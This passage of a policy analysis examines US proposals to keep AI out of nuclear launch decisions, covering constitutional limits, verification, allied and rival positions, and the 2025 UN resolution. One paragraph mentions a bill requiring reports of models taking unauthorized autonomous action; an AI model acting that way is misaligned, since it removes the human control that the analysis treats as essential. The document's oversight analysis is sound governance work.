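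A ban on spending has a somewhat stronger constitutional basis than a ban on conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations*, even defenders of broad presidential war powers seem to accept that Congress can end a military operation by cutting off all its money, though a few object to partial limits. *Funding Restrictions and Separation of Powers* (2018) argues that a president's war powers exist only to the extent that Congress pays for them, so Congress can attach almost any condition to the money. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has not accepted this argument. In *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations Operational or Tactical Control*, it concluded that a proposed restriction on funds for putting US troops under UN command would be unconstitutional.

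#### A rule about tools

A ban on AI in launches generally intrudes less on the president's authority than a limit on first use. The 2017 bill would have barred the president from ordering some strikes. Slotkin's clause would still let the president choose any target, weapon and time, provided that people carried out the order without AI. It is more like the two-person rule for launch crews, and it fits easily within Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces.

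The Senate committee's ban on AI *decisions* intrudes even less on the president's authority, because it stops a machine from making the president's choice. To challenge it, a president would have to claim a constitutional right to delegate that choice to software. President Eisenhower set a partial precedent by authorizing some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, but those commanders could judge the situation and answer for what they did.

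The president's case would be strongest after a surprise attack, if most of the launch crews were dead and only an automated system could retaliate quickly. The ban could then determine whether the country retaliated at all, not just which tools it used. The president's constitutional powers are also greatest in defending the country. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, the Supreme Court held that a president is "bound to resist force by force" without waiting for Congress, although no statute barred the president's actions in that case. Missile submarines make this scenario less likely, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would surely raise it.

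Javits's distinction suggests that Congress could avoid the problem by forbidding the Pentagon to build an AI launch system. The president would then have no such system to use, so Congress would not need to forbid its use. Slotkin's clause does not restrict development, where a ban would have the strongest constitutional basis and be easiest to enforce.

Mulligan doubts that a court would settle such a dispute. He writes that many scholars expect Congress and the president to negotiate an answer, if they reach one at all.

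### What inspectors would have to look for

Even if the Pentagon meant to comply, Congress could find compliance hard to verify, because AI could enter NC3 as one component of a larger program. A contractor might add a trained model to a message filter in a routine update without anyone thinking of it as a nuclear AI project. A list of AI products would miss that model, so a useful inventory would have to list components and what each one does. The Pentagon would have to revise the inventory whenever the software changed.

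A ban on using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons is easier to check than a ban on using it to decide whether to do so. Inspectors could concentrate on the equipment that unlocks, fires and detonates the weapons, and the Pentagon could comply by keeping AI off that equipment. To check a ban on AI in the decision, inspectors would have to trace how software influenced a choice that a person formally made.

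Human control could also shrink to pressing a button there, if a hurried president approved whatever the software ranked first. Gillibrand's Senate bill has the best safeguard against this of any proposal. It would require that the people accountable for a high-consequence AI system be trained in how it fails, receive information about the basis for its recommendations, and have the "practical ability" to override it. But the information requirement applies only where "technically feasible", and no training could give a president more than a few minutes to decide. The Pentagon could test practical ability by planting false warnings in exercises and recording how often officers caught them. Given the evidence on automation bias, these tests would reveal more than a written procedure would.

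Besides an inventory, a checkable rule would need realistic tests, logs that investigators could examine later and a named official responsible for compliance. The table compares current law with three proposals. The last column relies on Liang's description of the committee's draft.

| Requirement | Current law | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI in NC3 | None | None | Partial, through notices of new categories of use | None described |
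| Testing | Assessment of systems with at least 500 users, due by January 2028 | Only for autonomous-weapons waivers | Before deployment | Required for covered systems |
| Logs | No specific rule for NC3 | None | Required | Records of targeting data and logic, plus a database of incidents |
| Named responsible official | None | None for the nuclear clause | Required for each approved system | Responsibility for commanders and operators, but no named official described |

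Gillibrand's bill comes closest, because its definition of high-consequence AI mentions "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", which could cover the whole network. But the only nuclear uses the Secretary must put in that category are targeting and launch. Warning software would get the extra scrutiny only if the Secretary added it or it fell under another heading. The bill also regulates approval for deployment, so the Pentagon could argue that AI already in service needs no new approval.

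Another part of the bill would give Congress information that originates outside the Pentagon. Companies that supply the most advanced models would have to report theft or tampering within 72 hours and worrying behavior by a model, such as unauthorized autonomous action, within seven days. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. These reports could expose a dangerous component, but they wouldn't cover software the Pentagon wrote itself.

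These duties apply only to AI that the Pentagon acknowledges using. They wouldn't cover a system that officials had decided wasn't AI or had no part in execution, and Congress would most need to check those decisions. An inventory should therefore include borderline systems, with a written reason for each exclusion, signed by the official who made the decision. Most of the inventory would have to be classified, but auditors with clearances could compare it with the installed software. No enacted or proposed text requires such an inventory.

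## Have other nuclear powers accepted the same limit?

No other nuclear-armed state appears to have passed a law that keeps AI out of a nuclear launch. The United States, Britain, France and China have publicly promised to keep people in control. Their promises cover different parts of a launch and, unlike Slotkin's nuclear clause, none would bar AI from helping to carry one out. Russia argues that such promises are premature.

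| State | Position on human control | Form and date | Vote on the 2025 UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision | Joint statements, 2022 and 2025; statement with China, 2024; section 1638, 2024 | Against |
| Britain and France | The same wording | Joint statements, 2022 and 2025 | Against |
| China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement with the United States, 2024 | Abstained |
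| Russia | Promises are premature without agreed definitions | Speech, October 2025 | Against |
| India | Only civilian political leaders can authorize nuclear retaliation | Published doctrine, 2003 | Abstained |
| Pakistan | No known promise about AI | Comments on the resolution, 2025 | Abstained |
| Israel | No known promise; it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | None | Against |
| North Korea | A strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system | Law, 2022 | Against |

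Apart from section 1638, the only law in the table is North Korea's, which provides for launching nuclear weapons "automatically" in some cases rather than restricting it. The law doesn't mention AI, and "automatically" could mean that officers, rather than a machine, would fire under standing orders. India's doctrine, which long predates the current debate, specifies who may order a strike but not what software may do before or after the order.

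### Two promises with different wording

The United States, Britain and France made their commitment in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in nearly the same words as that year's US Nuclear Posture Review. The Trump administration joined in repeating it on 31 October 2025, in *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered at the UN on behalf of all three. The three governments promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later, the administration's report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty left out the words "all actions critical to".

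China has accepted a narrower limit, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not warning or execution. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

The Biden-Xi statement comes close to the Senate committee's ban on AI *decisions*, although it is a political statement and not a law. The three Western powers' promise covers more of the launch process, but it allows AI at every step as long as people keep control.

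### The UN vote of December 2025

In October 2025, Mexico and five other states without nuclear weapons submitted a draft resolution on the subject to the UN General Assembly. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

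In the resolution, which isn't legally binding, the Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Six voted against and three abstained. The United Nations lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the other opponents.

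The vote is poor evidence that those governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and in the next sentence they repeated their commitment to human control. They had a point, since the only benefits the text mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification, and it doesn't mention clearer warning of an attack. But the objection didn't require a vote against the resolution. Australia also wanted more on the benefits and still supported it, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

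In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan argued that the text missed risks outside command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear states run those systems and how much they disclose about them.

Egypt voted in favor but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition. Mexico's delegate complained in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the nuclear powers had rejected Mexico's efforts to find common ground with them.

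#### Russia's objections

Russia's delegate, explaining its vote on 30 October 2025, argued that states with nuclear weapons should discuss the subject mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. The delegate also called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, which would make any commitment speculative and open to many interpretations.

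The complaint about definitions is the most persuasive of these. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, also thought it failed to address what human control requires specifically for nuclear weapons. Even the meaning of "AI" varies. RSIS uses the term for systems trained on large amounts of data, as opposed to systems that follow programmed rules, while the Slotkin bill's definition can cover some programs built entirely from hand-written rules. Two governments could therefore sign the same ban and disagree about whether it prohibits a launch system that follows fixed rules.

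But this argument works better against a treaty on AI than against a promise to keep humans in control. Biden and Xi could agree that a human must control the decision to use nuclear weapons without defining AI, because the promise would apply to any machine. They still left "control" undefined. Russia could make the same limited promise, and the resolution urged other governments to do so. The resolution noted existing declarations from the United States, China, Britain and France, but none from Russia, the only other nuclear power recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

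#### The subject returns in 2026

The Assembly added the use of AI in nuclear command to the provisional agenda for its 2026 session. It is unclear whether the Assembly has since voted on a new text and, if so, how the nuclear powers voted.

The division has continued outside the Assembly. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press story published by WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Two weeks earlier, opposition from countries including the United States and Russia had weakened an agreement on autonomous weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

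### What did Trump and Xi agree in November 2026?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that SI, or "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters story on AsiaOne, 2026).

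Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

Neither Bessent's quoted remarks nor the quoted phrase from China's account mentions nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether the leaders discussed them. If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it would cover a nuclear strike, because that is a major military action.

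It is unclear how much the agreement would require. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of "major" actions. He also said that no major operation should be launched without a human "being involved". "Launched" could cover carrying out an order as well as giving it, but "being involved" is a weaker standard than the control that Biden and Xi affirmed. An officer who watched a screen while software fired the missiles would arguably be involved. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

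The 2024 statement remains the clearer commitment on nuclear weapons, since it names them and both presidents affirmed the same words. Neither government is reported to have withdrawn it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the newer agreement in writing.

### Would a US law make a joint commitment more credible?

One argument for passing a ban is that other governments would trust an American promise more if it were law. The best evidence is how easily Trump canceled the 2024 prohibition. Congress could repeal a statute only by public votes, so Chinese and Russian officials would get some warning before the United States abandoned the limit.

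Published rules may also build trust more generally. Australia told the UN committee that openness about nuclear policies and doctrines could contribute significantly to trust, and the Assembly's resolution asks nuclear states to publish theirs. A statute would partly meet that request.

The timing of the Biden-Xi statement weakens the argument. Biden and Xi made it five weeks before Biden signed section 1638, when no US statute dealt with AI and nuclear launch. China evidently didn't need an American law to agree to the statement. It might want one before agreeing to something more demanding, but there is no public evidence that it has asked for one.

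A statute also shows only what the Pentagon may lawfully do. Foreign officials would know even less than Congress about how the Pentagon applied it. The law would let them see if the United States openly withdrew from the commitment, but it would not help them detect a secret violation.

A statute would probably add a little credibility, and its wording matters. The Senate committee's version would put into American law roughly what China has already affirmed, so US diplomats could present it as carrying out a shared commitment and ask China to do the same. The Slotkin clause would go beyond anything the United States has persuaded another nuclear power to accept. That may be a good reason to pass it as an example, but it makes the clause weaker evidence that the United States is keeping an existing promise.

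### Would a one-sided ban give something away?

The opposite argument is that the United States would obey its own law while Russia or China secretly ignored the same limit. The US delegate told the UN on 3 November 2025 that effective verification can help stop one side from cheating for a strategic advantage. The delegate was discussing arms control and disarmament, not AI, but command software would be especially hard to verify.

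Satellites that photograph missile silos can't show whether a person or a program would give the order to fire. Even if inspectors examined the software, a government could change it after they left. No government would want to allow such an inspection, because an inspector who understood a command system well enough to check it might also learn how to disable it. RSIS describes these systems as isolated and opaque by design, and says nuclear states have consistently been reluctant to disclose details.

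The three largest nuclear powers have shown little sign of changing this. China told the UN committee that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions. Russia said it would not take part in a proposed UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The United States voted against the group, citing its cost. None of these positions was about AI, but governments that can't agree on a group to study how to verify disarmament are unlikely to let foreigners inspect their launch software.

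Opponents of a one-sided ban are right that nobody could check compliance, but they also need to show that a state would benefit from cheating. A state would gain much less by secretly letting AI fire its missiles than by hiding extra missiles from a treaty partner, because human crews can already launch within minutes of an order. It would also take on the risk that its own system might fire by mistake.

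Copying an automated launch system wouldn't protect the United States. If a Russian system misread a satellite fault as an attack, an American one couldn't correct the error and might make its own. American submarines could retaliate with or without such a system. The United States had no way to inspect the Soviet Perimeter system during the Cold War either, and it is not known to have built a counterpart.

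A ban might still weaken deterrence somewhat if Schwartz and Horowitz are right that automated threats are more credible, because a president bound by the ban couldn't lawfully make one. But the United States has promised since 2022 that people will control the execution of a nuclear decision, so it has already given up most of that threat. For the same reason, offering to give up the option to automate a launch would gain it little in talks with Russia or China.

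The ban would create a more serious disadvantage if "execution" were read broadly enough to cover relaying orders. Russia and China could then use AI to get an order through a damaged network, while the Pentagon could not. This would matter because a retaliatory force deters an attack only if the order can reach it. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that the clause does not cover communications, which would not require inspecting any other country's software.
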